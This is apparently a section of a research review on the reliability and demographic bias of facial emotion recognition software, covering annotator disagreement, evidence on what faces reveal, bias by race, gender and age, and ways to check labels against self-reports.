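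Annotators disagreed even more about faces labelled "none". When one annotator chose "none", the other did so only 10% of the time, and chose a negative emotion (including contempt) 41% of the time, neutral 23% and happiness 12%. Mollahosseini and colleagues looked at some of these pictures and thought they showed very subtle emotions. "None" was also the correct label for a focused or confused face. Since most AffectNet images had a single annotator, some focused faces are probably labelled as anger or sadness in the training data.

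People agree better on valence, meaning how positive or negative a face looks. AffectNet's annotators had a concordance of 0.82 for valence and 0.55 for arousal (how calm or excited a face looks). The labelling program may have raised agreement on valence, because it warned annotators when the valence didn't suit the emotion they had chosen. Even so, the two annotators disagreed on whether almost a fifth of the faces looked positive or negative.

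Kim and Wallraven (2021), in *Label quality in AffectNet*, had 13 people relabel 800 AffectNet images, 100 from each of the eight emotion classes. Only 17% of the 10,400 votes matched the original label (the paper's discussion gives 13%). Votes unrelated to the original labels would match 12.5% of the time, so the agreement was barely better than chance.

A trained annotator had picked the 800 images for being confusing, so this result can't be applied to AffectNet as a whole. On these doubtful images, the 13 raters chose neutral and happiness far more often than the original annotators had, and contempt, fear, sadness and disgust far less often. They relabelled many "contempt" images as happy or neutral. Part of this shift is due to how the images were selected, since 500 of the 800 came from negative classes. The raters also had no "none" or "uncertain" option, so neutral was the obvious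 choice for an unclear face.

These raters, too, agreed more on valence, with an average correlation between two raters of 0.87 for valence and 0.55 for how they distributed their emotion labels. A network trained on AffectNet's valence scores correlated with the raters as well as they did with each other.

FERPlus raters rarely settled on disgust or contempt. The percentages that Barsoum and colleagues published imply that only 19 images in their test set had a majority for disgust and 24 had a majority for contempt. Their best network matched the majority for 94% of happy faces and 90% of neutral ones, but for only 5 of the 19 disgusted faces and 1 of the 24 contemptuous ones. It labelled 13 of the contemptuous faces neutral.

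### Several emotions instead of one label

When raters disagree, a single label discards the minority's view. Barsoum and colleagues tested three ways of keeping it during training. The first counted any emotion with more than 30% of the votes as correct. The second drew a label at random from the votes each time an image was used, so a face with four of ten votes for sadness would be labelled sad about 40% of the time. The third used the vote shares as the target. The second and third methods each raised accuracy by more than one percentage point over training on majority labels. They still scored all the networks against the majority label, so the test did not measure how well the networks predicted disagreement between raters.

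AffectNet has too few votes per image for this. Cardia Neto, Ferrari and Berretti (2026), in *Revisiting Emotions Representation for Recognition in the Wild*, calculate a distribution from the valence and arousal scores that AffectNet already contains. They rely on a 1977 study by Russell and Mehrabian, which gives the typical valence, arousal and dominance (the feeling of being in control) of 151 emotion words, along with how much each varies. For every emotion, the method calculates how likely the face's three values would be, and then turns these likelihoods into shares:

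share of emotion k = likelihood of k / sum of the likelihoods of all emotions

If the likelihoods were 0.6 for anger, 0.5 for disgust, 0.1 for sadness and close to zero for the rest, the face would be 50% anger, 42% disgust and 8% sadness.

The researchers include dominance to help distinguish anger from disgust, which have similar valence and arousal. AffectNet has no dominance scores, so they estimate them. The paper's formulas use only valence and arousal to calculate the estimate, so it adds no new information about the face.

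To check the new labels, 22 people rated 126 images using a slider from 0 to 1 for each of seven emotions. If the sliders added up to less than 1, the remainder counted as neutral. Averaged over all the images, the raters' distributions looked much like the calculated ones. For individual images, the difference averaged 0.21 on the Jensen–Shannon measure, where 0 means identical distributions. The paper doesn't report how much the raters differed from each other, so it is hard to say whether 0.21 is good.

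Users and the method differed most on contempt, fear and neutral. Users saw more contempt and fear than the method calculated, and less neutral. Cardia Neto and colleagues conclude that people don't really perceive complete neutrality, and that neutral is a poor choice for an emotion class. The sliders alone could have produced this result. A user who sees a faint trace of five emotions and sets each slider to 0.2 leaves nothing for neutral, even though the face may be almost expressionless. The researchers also mention that users may have felt pushed to find an emotion.

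When the researchers took the strongest emotion from a network trained on the new labels as its answer, it matched at most 43% of AffectNet's original labels, compared with 64% for POSTER++. They point out that the network had learned a different task from different labels. A distribution is probably most useful when two emotions have nearly equal shares, because a tutor could then wait for more evidence before it reacts.

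### Winners and losers without their bodies

Adding more raters can't help if the face alone doesn't show which emotion the person felt. In *Body cues, not facial expressions, discriminate between intense positive and negative emotions* (2012), the psychologists Hillel Aviezer, Yaacov Trope and Alexander Todorov tested photographs of people at moments of extreme emotion, including professional tennis players who had just won or lost a point. They took the reference label from the situation, so nobody had to interpret the face to assign it.

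In Princeton University's *Don't read my lips!* (2013), three groups of 15 people saw the face alone, the body alone, or both. Those who saw only the face did no better than chance, while the other two groups were far more accurate. Yet 53% of the people who saw both said they had relied on the face. When the researchers put a winner's face on a loser's body, participants usually judged the picture by the body.

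Observers who saw only the faces tended to judge both winners and losers as negative rather than guessing at random. In *Can We Distinguish Emotions from Faces?* (2016), 32 students in Shanghai judged losing faces correctly 92% of the time and winning faces 39% of the time. Accuracy for bodies alone was 89%. The result for faces resembles that of Kar and colleagues' mathematics tutor. The Shanghai study used only nine faces, so one or two odd pictures could have changed its figures considerably.

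The winners' faces differed from the losers' faces. In *Thrill of Victory or Agony of Defeat?* (Aviezer, Messinger and colleagues, 2015), trained coders recorded four movements in 88 winning and 88 losing faces from the original experiment.

| Movement (action unit) | Winners (%) | Losers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mouth stretched open (27) | 53 | 32 |
| Raised cheeks (6) | 52 | 40 |
| Lowered brows (4) | 45 | 36 |
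| Raised lip corners (12) | 27 | 10 |

Only the differences for the open mouth and the smile were statistically significant. A formula based on these two movements correctly sorted 65% of the faces as winners or losers, where guessing would give 50%. But people did not use this information. The researchers showed the faces to 75 new participants and told a third of them, correctly, that more expressive faces were more likely to belong to winners. Another third heard the opposite, and the rest got no hint. All three groups gave nearly the same ratings and failed to tell winners and losers apart.

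People were more accurate on an easier task. In *Can Perceivers Differentiate Intense Facial Expressions?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), 36 students saw a winner's face and a loser's face side by side and picked the winner or the loser. They were right 63% of the time for intense expressions and 83% of the time for moderate ones, taken from match videos within a second after the peak. Accuracy may be lower than 83% for everyday faces, because the researchers chose moderate faces with an obvious positive or negative movement.

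When another 45 students rated the same faces one at a time, from 1 (most negative) to 7 (most positive), the intense faces averaged 3.1 for winners and 2.9 for losers. The moderate faces averaged 4.5 for winners and 2.1 for losers. Extreme emotion therefore makes a positive face hard to recognise, but the difference between winners and losers is usually visible a second later.

These experiments tested people rather than software, and most students working on a geometry problem don't have the expressions of a tennis player at match point. But the movements in the table would also mislead software. Of the 72 faces with lowered brows, 40 belonged to winners, so a program that treated lowered brows as a sign of anger would have been wrong about the situation more often than not.

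### What the situation adds

Most facial emotion recognition software analyses only the cropped face, like the group that saw only faces, but the people who supply the reference labels often see more. AffectNet's annotators labelled pictures in which a green box marked the face, so they could apparently see some of the surroundings. As with Küntzler and colleagues' film stills, some of the software's errors may therefore involve emotions that the raters inferred from the scene.

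Giving software information about the situation can help. In Kaur and colleagues' office study, the rule based on typing, mouse use and posture helped. Vision-language models can use more of the situation because they can process the whole image, as Gemini did with Hong and colleagues' videos of craft work.

In the Shanghai study's spliced tennis pictures, where face and body came from opposite outcomes, participants' judgements agreed with the face in only 9% of cases. A model that gave the scene that much weight could label the situation instead of the person. It might label every student who frowns at an equation as concentrating, including those who are close to giving up. A fair test of scene information would therefore need to include people who feel different things in the same situation and report results separately for each emotion.

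### How often do angry people scowl?

The best-known review of what faces reveal is by Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*. They examined what they call the common view, that each emotion has a characteristic facial expression from which others can infer it. For this to work, people would have to make the expression reliably when they feel the emotion. They would also have to make it specifically, which means rarely at other times. And the link would have to hold across situations and cultures. (Evidence on culture belongs to the next section.)

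Reliability was low. The review draws on a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, in which people made the expected expression in 22% of emotional events on average, ranging from 11% to 35% for individual emotions. The correlation between the strength of an expression and the measure of emotion averaged 0.31. In Waisman Center's *Emotion-detection applications built on outdated science, report warns*, Lisa Feldman Barrett says that angry people make the expected expression about 25% of the time. She explains that they may also cry, smile or widen their eyes, and that people also scowl when they are concentrating or have a stomach ache.

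Happiness has the same problem. The review describes two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match. Only 8 of 55 winners in the first study and 25 of 119 in the second smiled with raised cheeks, which psychologists often regard as a sign of real joy. All eight in the first study did so while interacting with someone. Smiling depended more on having an audience than on how happy the winners said they were.

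Specificity is largely unknown, because most studies don't report how often people make an expression without feeling the emotion. It affects how often a scowl means anger, as an invented example shows. Suppose a person is angry in 100 of 1,000 moments and scowls in 25 of those. If the person also scowls in 2% of the other 900 moments, that adds 18 scowls, and 25 of the 43 scowls (58%) mean anger. If the person often scowls while concentrating, and so scowls in 10% of the other moments, that adds 90 scowls, and only 25 of the 115 (22%) mean anger. In both cases, software that relied on scowls and detected every one would find only a quarter of the angry moments.

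In one study, an adult held one-year-olds' arms to make them angry, and 24% showed the expected angry face, 54% the facial movements for surprise and 25% those for joy. Infants can't say what they felt, so the researchers had to assume that the situation caused anger. Studies of adults have a milder version of this problem, because researchers must rely on self-report, an observer's judgement or an assumption about the situation to decide which emotion was present.

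Northeastern University's *You can't determine emotion from someone's facial movements* describes a further weakness in the experiments behind many expectations about how faces show emotion. Researchers usually asked ordinary people or amateur actors to show an emotion after a one-sentence prompt, such as one about a cousin's death. Barrett argues that such prompts lead people to produce stereotypes. She and her co-authors later studied photographs of professional actors instead, and she concludes that the same facial configuration can express anger, happiness or another emotion depending on the context.

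Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner, Disa Sauter and Jessica Tracy, who see more information in the face than the review does, replied in the same journal issue. According to the Waisman Center's summary, they accept that expressions don't correspond one-to-one with six emotions, but maintain that most scientists consider expressions meaningful. They think researchers should measure many more responses, including head and body movements and the voice, and distinguish more specific expressions, such as an embarrassed smile.

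This reply is right that a low match with six fixed expressions doesn't prove that faces contain little information. Such a comparison counts an angry person who presses their lips together without scowling as a mismatch, although an observer might still recognise the anger. The review's figures are compatible with this argument, because people made the expected expressions more often than chance for every emotion tested except fear. The tennis faces also contained information that observers overlooked.

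The two sides disagree mainly about why expressions vary. In the basic-emotion approach, which Keltner and others have developed, each emotion has a core expression that people alter or suppress because of social rules or self-control. Barrett and colleagues take more seriously the possibility that the variation is part of the expression, because people move their faces in whatever way suits the situation. If the basic-emotion view is right, better measurement of the face, voice and body should recover much of the emotion. Software would need to know the situation before it could interpret a movement if the second view is right. Neither view supports inferring anger from a scowl alone, but a seven-class system does something close to this when it labels a concentrating student angry.

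The European Union's AI Act of 2024 prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban took effect in February 2025. The Act's preamble lists limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability as key shortcomings of such systems, the same three problems that Barrett and colleagues identify.

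## How do the errors differ by culture, race, gender and age?

The errors differ in direction as well as size. In a test on posed photographs, two systems missed anger and sadness much more often on East Asian faces than on Western ones, but still recognised most smiles. The best-documented error on Black faces is extra negative labels. One network trained on internet photographs labelled too many women and too few men happy. Software misses many of children's emotions. It also misses emotions in older adults and mistakes their neutral faces for sad or angry ones.

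A gap between two groups can have several causes. People in the two groups may move their faces differently when they feel or pose the same emotion. The raters who supply the reference labels may judge the same movement differently because of their own culture or whose face they see. Or the software may score the same movement differently on different faces. More varied training pictures could fix a system that overlooks a frown on some faces, but they wouldn't help if the raters had called a face angry only because it was a man's. Most studies can't fully separate these causes.

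### Do cultures agree on what a face means?

The psychologist Rachael Jack and her colleagues studied which facial movements people expect to see for each emotion. A computer combined randomly chosen movements into animations, and observers sorted them into the six basic emotions. The animations lasted 1.25 seconds and drew on 42 action units, according to *Revealing the information contents of memory within the stimulus information representation framework*. If an observer answers "anger" mainly when the animation includes lowered brows, then lowered brows are part of that observer's idea of an angry face. The researchers therefore didn't have to decide beforehand what anger looks like.

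*Combining GAN with reverse correlation to construct personalized facial expressions* describes an experiment with 4,800 animations, 15 Western observers and 15 East Asian observers. *Representations of facial expressions since Darwin* reports that the European observers associated each emotion with its own set of facial movements and relied more on the mouth. The Chinese observers relied more on the eyes, and their sets of movements were less consistent and partly overlapped between emotions.

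These results concern what observers expect, not the faces people make when angry. They matter for software mainly because raters from another culture might label the same training photographs differently. *East Asian Young and Older Adult Perceptions of Emotional Faces* notes that Western participants labelled standard expressions consistently, while East Asian participants spread their answers over several emotions. It adds that Maria Gendron and her colleagues also found differences among the Himba of Namibia. *Data-driven psychophysical methods to diversify SIAs and address bias*, a review, reports that people in East Asian cultures often recognise fear, surprise, anger and disgust less well in standard pictures. It doesn't list happiness among these emotions, but mentions that a broad smile may suggest competence in Western societies and naivety in Eastern ones.

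There is also evidence that people in different countries interpret facial expressions in similar ways. In *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* (Brooks, Kim and colleagues, 2024), 5,833 people in six countries imitated expressions from 4,659 natural photographs, producing 423,193 new pictures. They also rated, in their own language, what each expression meant, using 48 emotions and mental states. Because many different people imitated the same expression, the researchers could train a neural network to predict its meaning from the movements while ignoring the person's appearance and surroundings. Using the network, they found 28 distinct dimensions of meaning, and their results support considerable overlap between the countries. Several of the researchers, including Alan Cowen, work for Hume AI, which develops emotion-recognition technology.

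The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to, because Jack's observers had to fit every animation into one of six categories, while participants in Brooks and colleagues' study could choose among 48 states. People in different countries may agree on many finer meanings even if the six standard expressions suit Western observers better. Neither experiment recorded how people move their faces in daily life, so neither shows whether, for example, angry students in Taipei frown as often as those in Berlin.

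### Western and East Asian faces

*The cross-race effect in automatic facial expression recognition violates measurement invariance* (Li, Yeh and Huang, 2023) tested FaceReader 9 and the open-source program DeepFace on two Western and two Taiwanese sets of posed photographs. The study used only pictures on which at least 90% of human raters agreed. Too few fearful and disgusted faces qualified, so the comparison covers four emotions. The table gives recall in per cent, first for Western and then for East Asian faces.

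| | FaceReader 9 | DeepFace |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 100 → 96 | 100 → 89 |
| Surprise | 100 → 93 | 68 → 65 |
| Anger | 98 → 65 | 86 → 62 |
| Sadness | 100 → 59 | 79 → 48 |

FaceReader's scores fell by 33 points for anger and 41 for sadness, but only 4 for happiness, even though the researchers used its model for East Asian faces. Li and colleagues conclude that happiness scores are accurate across races and suitable for cross-cultural research. That somewhat overstates the accuracy of DeepFace, which missed about one in nine East Asian smiles and none of the Western ones. Recall also doesn't measure how often a program reports happiness that isn't there.

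The averages combine two Taiwanese sets with very different results for anger. FaceReader recognised 17 of 19 angry faces in one set, which shows professional performers, but only 5 of 15 in the other, where two thirds of the people are older adults. Among the younger East Asian faces in both sets, it recognised 86% of the angry ones, compared with 98% for Western faces, and only 64% of the sad ones, compared with 100% for Western faces. Age may therefore explain much of the gap for anger, but the gap for sadness is still large without the older faces. The percentages for younger East Asian faces are based on 22 angry and 39 sad faces.

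The second Taiwanese set may also contain less clear expressions. The researchers calculated agreement for the other sets from hundreds of individual raters, but for this one they had only four average ratings, one each for younger men, younger women, older men and older women. A photograph could pass if the averages agreed, even if many individuals saw a different emotion.

Li and colleagues attribute the gap to training data with few East Asian faces. They didn't measure facial movements, so they can't rule out that the Taiwanese models also posed anger and sadness differently. Either way, human raters recognised emotions that the software missed. The study can't show whether software also gives East Asian faces extra negative labels, because the researchers left out the neutral Taiwanese photographs, which had no ratings.

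### Black and white faces

Rhue (2018), in *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions*, found that Face++ and Microsoft's Face API scored Black men higher than white men on negative emotions. She tested both systems on 400 official portraits of professional basketball players from the 2016 to 2017 season. The men were similar in age, build and clothing, and all faced the camera. On average, Face++ gave Black players twice the anger score of white players, and Microsoft's system gave them three times the contempt score. Rhue also describes the study in The Conversation's *Emotion reading tech fails the racial bias test*.

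Black and white players might have smiled to different degrees, so Rhue compared players matched by how much they smiled. Face++ still scored Black players as angrier than white players, however much they smiled. Microsoft's system scored Black players as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous, but the gap disappeared as the smiles widened.

Two portraits show how large the difference could be. Face++ gave nearly equal smile scores to Darren Collison, who is Black (48.7 out of 100), and Gordon Hayward, who is white (48.1). Yet it rated Collison 39.2% happy and 27% angry, and Hayward 59.7% happy and 0.13% angry. If happiness scored highest for both men, both would be labelled "happy", and a study that counted only labels would miss the difference. But the gap in anger scores would still affect a tutor that adds them up over time.

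The averages don't show how many players received a negative label. A few high scores can double an average, and a very small contempt score is still small when tripled. The pictures had no reference labels, so the study shows a difference between the groups, not each group's error rate. In Yang and colleagues' test on posed photographs, Face++ and Microsoft's system both labelled too few faces angry. A system can evidently report too little anger overall and still report too much for one group.

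Khan and Stinson (2025), in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, ran a study similar to Rhue's but with more groups and different photographs. They tested two research networks, one trained on RAF-DB and the other on AffectNet. The photographs came from FairFace, where annotators had recorded the race they thought each person belonged to. Khan and Stinson checked how many of the faces the networks labelled angry, sad, disgusted or contemptuous were actually smiling or neutral.

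| Observed race | Smiling (% of negative labels) | Neutral (% of negative labels) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 23.4 | 32.7 | 56.1 |
| Latino | 29.8 | 42.7 | 72.5 |
| Southeast Asian | 37.7 | 41.6 | 79.3 |
| East Asian | 35.6 | 47.8 | 83.4 |
| Black | 33.0 | 51.2 | 84.2 |
| Indian | 35.2 | 53.9 | 89.1 |

For neutral faces, the difference from white people was statistically significant for every group, including Middle Eastern people (51.4%), but for smiling faces it was not significant for Latino or Middle Eastern people. Even for white people, more than half of the negative labels went to smiling or neutral faces, so precision (the share of negative labels that were correct) was at most 44% for white faces and 16% for Black faces.

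Khan and Stinson conclude that the networks were more likely to give a negative label to a smiling person who wasn't white. But their figures show the share of negative labels that went to smiling people, which also depends on how many people in the photographs really look angry or sad. In an invented example, software treats two groups alike. Each group has 600 smiling people, and the software gives 5% of them, or 30, a negative label. It also finds 80% of the truly negative faces in each group. If the first group has 100 such faces and the second has 50, it correctly labels 80 and 40 of them. Smiling people then receive 27% of the negative labels in the first group (30/110) and 43% in the second (30/70).

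FairFace contains mostly smiling people, so differences in the number of negative faces could affect the result. Khan and Stinson also sampled up to 50 pictures for each combination of race and predicted emotion, which removes information about how often each group received negative labels. Their result fits Rhue's, but it is weaker evidence of bias than her comparison of players with similar smiles.

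Training data probably contributes, though not because it shows Black people as angry. *Faces of Fairness* (Hosseini, Fard and Mahoor, 2025) examined four large collections, AffectNet, ExpW, FER2013 and RAF-DB, using software to estimate age, gender and race. It found that about 59% of the faces were white, 14% Asian, 8% Black and 2% Indian. Roughly 7% of the Black faces were labelled "angry" and 40% "happy", compared with 8% and 43% of the white faces. A network trained on these pictures has few Black faces to learn from, but the labels don't link those faces with anger more than white ones. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the same is true of the training data for the commercial systems that Rhue tested.

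Hosseini and colleagues also trained seven networks on the combined collections and measured how far recall differed between groups. Averaged over the networks, the racial gap was about 21 points for surprise, 18 for sadness, 13 for happiness and 7 for anger, so it was not consistently larger for negative emotions. Some gaps may be due to chance, because the collections had almost no surprised or fearful Indian faces, for example. Hosseini and colleagues don't report which groups had lower recall, so the results don't show whether the networks missed a group's emotions more often or gave its faces extra negative labels.

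### Men and women

Raters may label men and women differently even when their faces move the same way. To test this, Chen and Joo (2021), in *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition*, used OpenFace to detect raised cheeks and raised lip corners, the two movements typical of happiness. They then compared how often raters labelled men and women "happy" when OpenFace detected the same movements. The table covers faces with both movements.

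| Collection | Men labelled happy (%) | Women labelled happy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ExpW (internet) | 80.1 | 87.0 |
| RAF-DB (internet) | 80.8 | 90.5 |
| AffectNet (internet) | 77.8 | 86.0 |
| Karolinska (posed) | 83.8 | 77.1 |
| Chicago Face Database (posed) | 88.4 | 89.0 |

The differences were significant in all three collections of internet pictures but in neither collection of posed ones. Chen and Joo think this is because experts checked the posed pictures more carefully. A simpler explanation is that the labels on posed pictures were largely determined by the emotion the people posing were asked to show, which left less room for raters' stereotypes.

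For anger, the pattern was reversed. Among RAF-DB faces with lowered brows, 29.5% of the men and 6.1% of the women were labelled "angry". The figures were 28.7% and 11.2% in AffectNet, and 14.5% and 12.6% in ExpW, where the difference was not significant. This comparison is looser than the one for happiness because it controlled for only one facial movement at a time. For example, the men with lowered brows may also have pressed their lips together more often than the women did.

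The comparison has another weakness, which affects happiness too. Chen and Joo argue that OpenFace is equally accurate for men and women, so any remaining gap must come from the raters. But equal accuracy isn't enough if women smile more often in the pictures. In Hosseini and colleagues' pooled data, about 53% of the women's faces and 35% of the men's had the label "happy". Suppose 50% of women and 35% of men really smile, and a detector is right about 89% of both smiling and unsmiling faces. The share of detected smiles that are real is then:

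women: 0.50 × 0.89 / (0.50 × 0.89 + 0.50 × 0.11) = 0.89

men: 0.35 × 0.89 / (0.35 × 0.89 + 0.65 × 0.11) = 0.81

Among people with a detected smile, unbiased raters would then label 89% of the women and 81% of the men as happy. That 8-point gap is about as large as the gaps in the table. It would also not appear in posed collections, where men and women smile equally often. Chen and Joo cite psychological experiments in which people saw women as happier than men when their smiles were equally strong, so rater bias is plausible, but their own figures probably overstate it.

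A network can learn this difference, whatever its origin. Chen and Joo trained one on ExpW and tested it on posed faces from the Chicago Face Database, after removing the easiest pictures. In the test, 36.3% of each gender were happy, but the network labelled 39.2% of the women and 33.4% of the men happy. It therefore over-detected happiness in women and missed some of it in men. The researchers then changed training labels until men and women with the same facial movements were labelled happy equally often, and trained on a subset balanced by gender and movement. The gap shrank from 5.7 points to 0.5. Because they changed both the labels and the mix of pictures, we can't attribute the improvement to the labels alone.

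Changing labels by hand introduces new errors, so Chen and Joo also developed a method that keeps the original labels. It trains the network to treat two faces as similar if their action units match, even if one is a man's and the other a woman's. In repeated tests, this cut the average gap for happiness from 5.9 points to 0.6, and the gap for anger from 6.4 to 1.8.

In Hosseini and colleagues' tests, recall differed most between men and women for the same two emotions, anger and happiness. Averaged over the seven networks, the gap was about 10 points for each, compared with 3 to 6 points for the other emotions. However, these tests used labels from the same collections, so if raters labelled too few women as angry, a network that copied this error would be scored as correct.

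Li and colleagues found no overall difference in accuracy between men and women for either FaceReader or DeepFace, but they used only posed faces whose expressions nearly all raters agreed on. Gender probably matters more when the expression is unclear. Race showed a similar pattern in Microsoft's system, which scored Black players as more contemptuous only when their expressions were ambiguous.

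### Children

In *A Comparative Analysis of Emotion-Detecting AI Systems*, Bryant and Howard (2019) tested eight commercial systems on roughly 2,600 photographs of children aged 2 to 17, drawn from five collections. All but one of the systems recognised happiness and surprise most easily, and fear and sadness were among the hardest. No system recognised more than two of the six emotions at least 80% of the time.

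The main error was failing to recognise an emotion. Microsoft's system recognised only 16.5% of the fearful children, but all of its "fear" labels were correct. Its precision was also high for disgust (95%) and sadness (85%). Bryant and Howard saw the same pattern in several systems and suspect that they require strong evidence before reporting an emotion. The published results cover the six emotions but not neutral, so they don't show how often the systems give calm children negative labels.

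Human raters did better, with average recall from 82% for fear to 95% for happiness. But the comparison favours them, because Bryant and Howard or the makers of the collections had already removed the photographs that people found hardest. They dropped those on which too few raters recognised the intended emotion, with cut-offs between 60% and 75%.

It's also unclear how much worse the systems do on children than on adults. Averaged over the emotions, Microsoft's system recognised 59% of the children's expressions, compared with 61% of adults' expressions in an earlier test. Another system, Sighthound, recognised 62% of the children's and 76% of the adults'. The adult test used different pictures, so even the larger difference may not be due to age alone. Better evidence that age matters comes from Hallmen, Kampa and André's study, in which a network became much more accurate on children's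 faces after retraining on photographs that included children.

### Older adults

In Li and colleagues' test, FaceReader recognised 92% of the younger East Asian faces and 77% of the older ones, while DeepFace recognised 80% and 61%. FaceReader's accuracy dropped mostly on negative emotions. It recognised 91% of the older happy faces but only 3 of the 12 angry ones and 2 of the 7 sad ones. DeepFace did slightly better on older sad faces than on younger sad faces, but with only seven older sad faces, the difference means little.

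These are missed emotions, but programs can also wrongly give older people negative labels, as happened with the neutral faces in *Bridging the gap in FER*. If age changes the resting shape of the face, a program trained on younger people may make both errors, labelling a neutral face as negative and missing a real frown.

Raters may add to the problem by labelling older people "happy" less often for the same expression. Chen and Joo looked at AffectNet faces where OpenFace had detected raised lip corners but no raised cheeks. Raters had labelled about 71% of people under 40 "happy", compared with 58% of those aged 40 or over. When OpenFace detected both movements, the figures were 84% and 78%. As with gender, part of this gap could come from detection errors if older people smile less often in these pictures.

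Hosseini and colleagues found smaller differences by age than by race or gender, but their results are weak evidence about the oldest and youngest people. Their software estimated that 98% of the faces belonged to people aged 16 to 53, 1% to people over 54 and 0.3% to children under 16. The software may have put too many people in the middle range, because Chen and Joo's age classifier put 7.5% of their AffectNet sample at 60 or over. In five of the seven networks, the largest gap in recall between age groups was for neutral faces. This would fit the errors on older people's neutral faces, but Hosseini and colleagues don't report which age group had the lower recall.

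### Audits of general AI models

Few recent audits of general models have tested how they label emotions on real faces. Hosseini and colleagues tested CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions, alongside six other networks. After further training on labelled faces, CLIP had the largest gender gap in recall for anger (15 points) and the largest racial gap for fear (27 points) of the seven. It also had the lowest accuracy, so newer vision-language models may behave differently.

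*Ask Me Again Differently* (2025) tested five vision-language models with yes-or-no questions about the personality of people in pictures. The models tended to associate negative traits with darker skin and positive traits with lighter skin. For every negative trait, four of the five models were no more likely than average to answer "yes" about women. These results are similar in direction to the findings on emotion software, but judging someone unfriendly is different from labelling their expression angry.

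*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) examines how emotion words affect the age, gender and race of the people that eight image generators produce. It found biases that also appeared with Chinese prompts. These biases could spread to emotion recognition if developers train it on generated images of faces without checking who appears in them.

*Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025) tested six language models on written captions instead of faces. The researchers changed only the gender of the person in the caption and compared the emotions the models inferred. None of the models showed a significant difference for pain, for example. A similar test for faces would keep the facial movements identical and change only the person's apparent gender, race or age. Any difference in the labels would then come from the software, not from how people move their faces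 or how raters judge them.

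## How should output be checked against people's own reports and corrections?

Researchers should ask people how they feel before showing them the software's label. People who see the label first leave some wrong labels unchanged, and those labels then count as correct. Self-reports are imperfect too, because people forget, summarise and use different words for the same feeling. When a report and a label disagree, the report can't show whether the software misread the face or the face didn't show the feeling, so a good test also has trained coders rate the expressions in some of the recordings.

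### Five ways to check the same label

Suppose a student is concentrating on an equation and the software labels the face "angry". The table shows how five designs would check that label.

| Design | What happens | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report before the label | The student says how they feel, and only then sees the label | Whether the label matches the feeling reported at that moment | Whether the face showed the feeling |
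| Self-report after the session | The student describes the session from memory, without seeing any labels | Whether the labels match what the student remembers | How the student felt at each moment |
| Corrected labels | The student sees "angry" and keeps or changes it | Whether the student accepts the label | What the student would have answered without seeing it |
| Outside raters | Other people look at the face and choose an emotion | Whether the software labels the face as observers would | What the student felt |
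| Trained coders | Coders record movements such as lowered brows, without naming an emotion | Whether the software missed a visible movement | What the movement meant |

Howell and colleagues' selfie study used the first design. Participants wrote their own reports before seeing the software's output, then rated the output's accuracy from 1 to 5. The label could therefore influence the rating but not the report.

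When outside raters supply the labels, the result depends on who they are. *EMOVOME* (2024), a study of spontaneous voice messages, trained the same kind of model on labels from an expert and from non-experts. The model trained on the expert's labels leaned towards positive valence, while the other tended to mistake neutral messages for positive or negative ones.

Trained coders are most useful in combination with self-report, as these invented cases show.

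| Student's report | Movements the coders see | Software's label | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | None | Angry | The software misread a still face |
| Concentrating | Lowered brows | Angry | The software detected a frown but linked it to the wrong state |
| Frustrated | Lowered brows, pressed lips | Neutral | The software missed a visible expression |
| Frustrated | None | Neutral | The face gave the software nothing to detect |

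The two "angry" labels look like the same error when checked only against self-report, as do the two "neutral" labels, but they need different remedies. A better detector could help with the still face and the missed expression, but interpreting the concentrating student's frown requires information about the situation.

### Why corrected labels flatter a system

In this invented example, students send a tutor 200 messages. They feel neutral in 100 messages and negative in the other 100. The software labels 70 of the neutral messages negative and 10 of the negative messages neutral. Afterwards the students review every label but leave 40% of the wrong ones unchanged.

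The students correct 42 of the 70 wrong negative labels and 6 of the 10 wrong neutral labels, leaving 28 negative and 4 neutral labels uncorrected. These 32 wrong labels become reference labels, so the software appears to have been right about them.

| Score | Against what students felt | Against the corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, negative | 90/100 = 0.90 | 118/124 = 0.95 |
| Precision, negative | 90/160 = 0.56 | 118/160 = 0.74 |
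| Recall, neutral | 30/100 = 0.30 | 34/76 = 0.45 |
| Precision, neutral | 30/40 = 0.75 | 34/40 = 0.85 |
| Accuracy | 120/200 = 0.60 | 152/200 = 0.76 |

The corrected labels raise every score, although the software's output is the same. They also make negative states look more common, with 124 negative turns instead of 100.

If people never change a correct label, a simple formula gives the size of the error in precision:

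measured precision = true precision + share left unchanged × (1 − true precision)

true precision = (measured precision − share left unchanged) / (1 − share left unchanged)

Kar and colleagues' mathematics tutor had a precision of 0.57 for negative states when its labels were compared with those corrected by users. If users left 20% of the wrong negative labels unchanged, the true precision was 0.46, and if they left 40%, it was 0.28. Nobody measured that share, so the true precision could also be close to 0.57. Users may also have changed some correct labels by mistake, which would make the measured precision too low.

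### Being told how you feel

There is good evidence that a displayed reading can change what people say about their own emotions. In *On Being Told How We Feel* (2018), Victoria Hollis and colleagues gave 64 people feedback from a skin conductance sensor. They told one group that the readings showed how "alert and engaged" participants were, told another that they showed how "stressed" participants were, and gave a third no interpretation. The description significantly influenced how participants judged their own emotions. Participants described ways of testing the system but still deferred to it, and some overrode their own judgement because they believed it had special access to their emotions.

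People's expectations may explain some of this deference. Hollis and colleagues also surveyed 188 people, many of whom expected such systems to measure their emotions objectively. In her dissertation, *On Being ‘Fitter, Happier, and More Productive’*, Hollis (2018) reports that people who wanted to track their stress or mood mainly hoped to understand themselves better. Someone using a device for that purpose has a reason to believe it when it disagrees with them.

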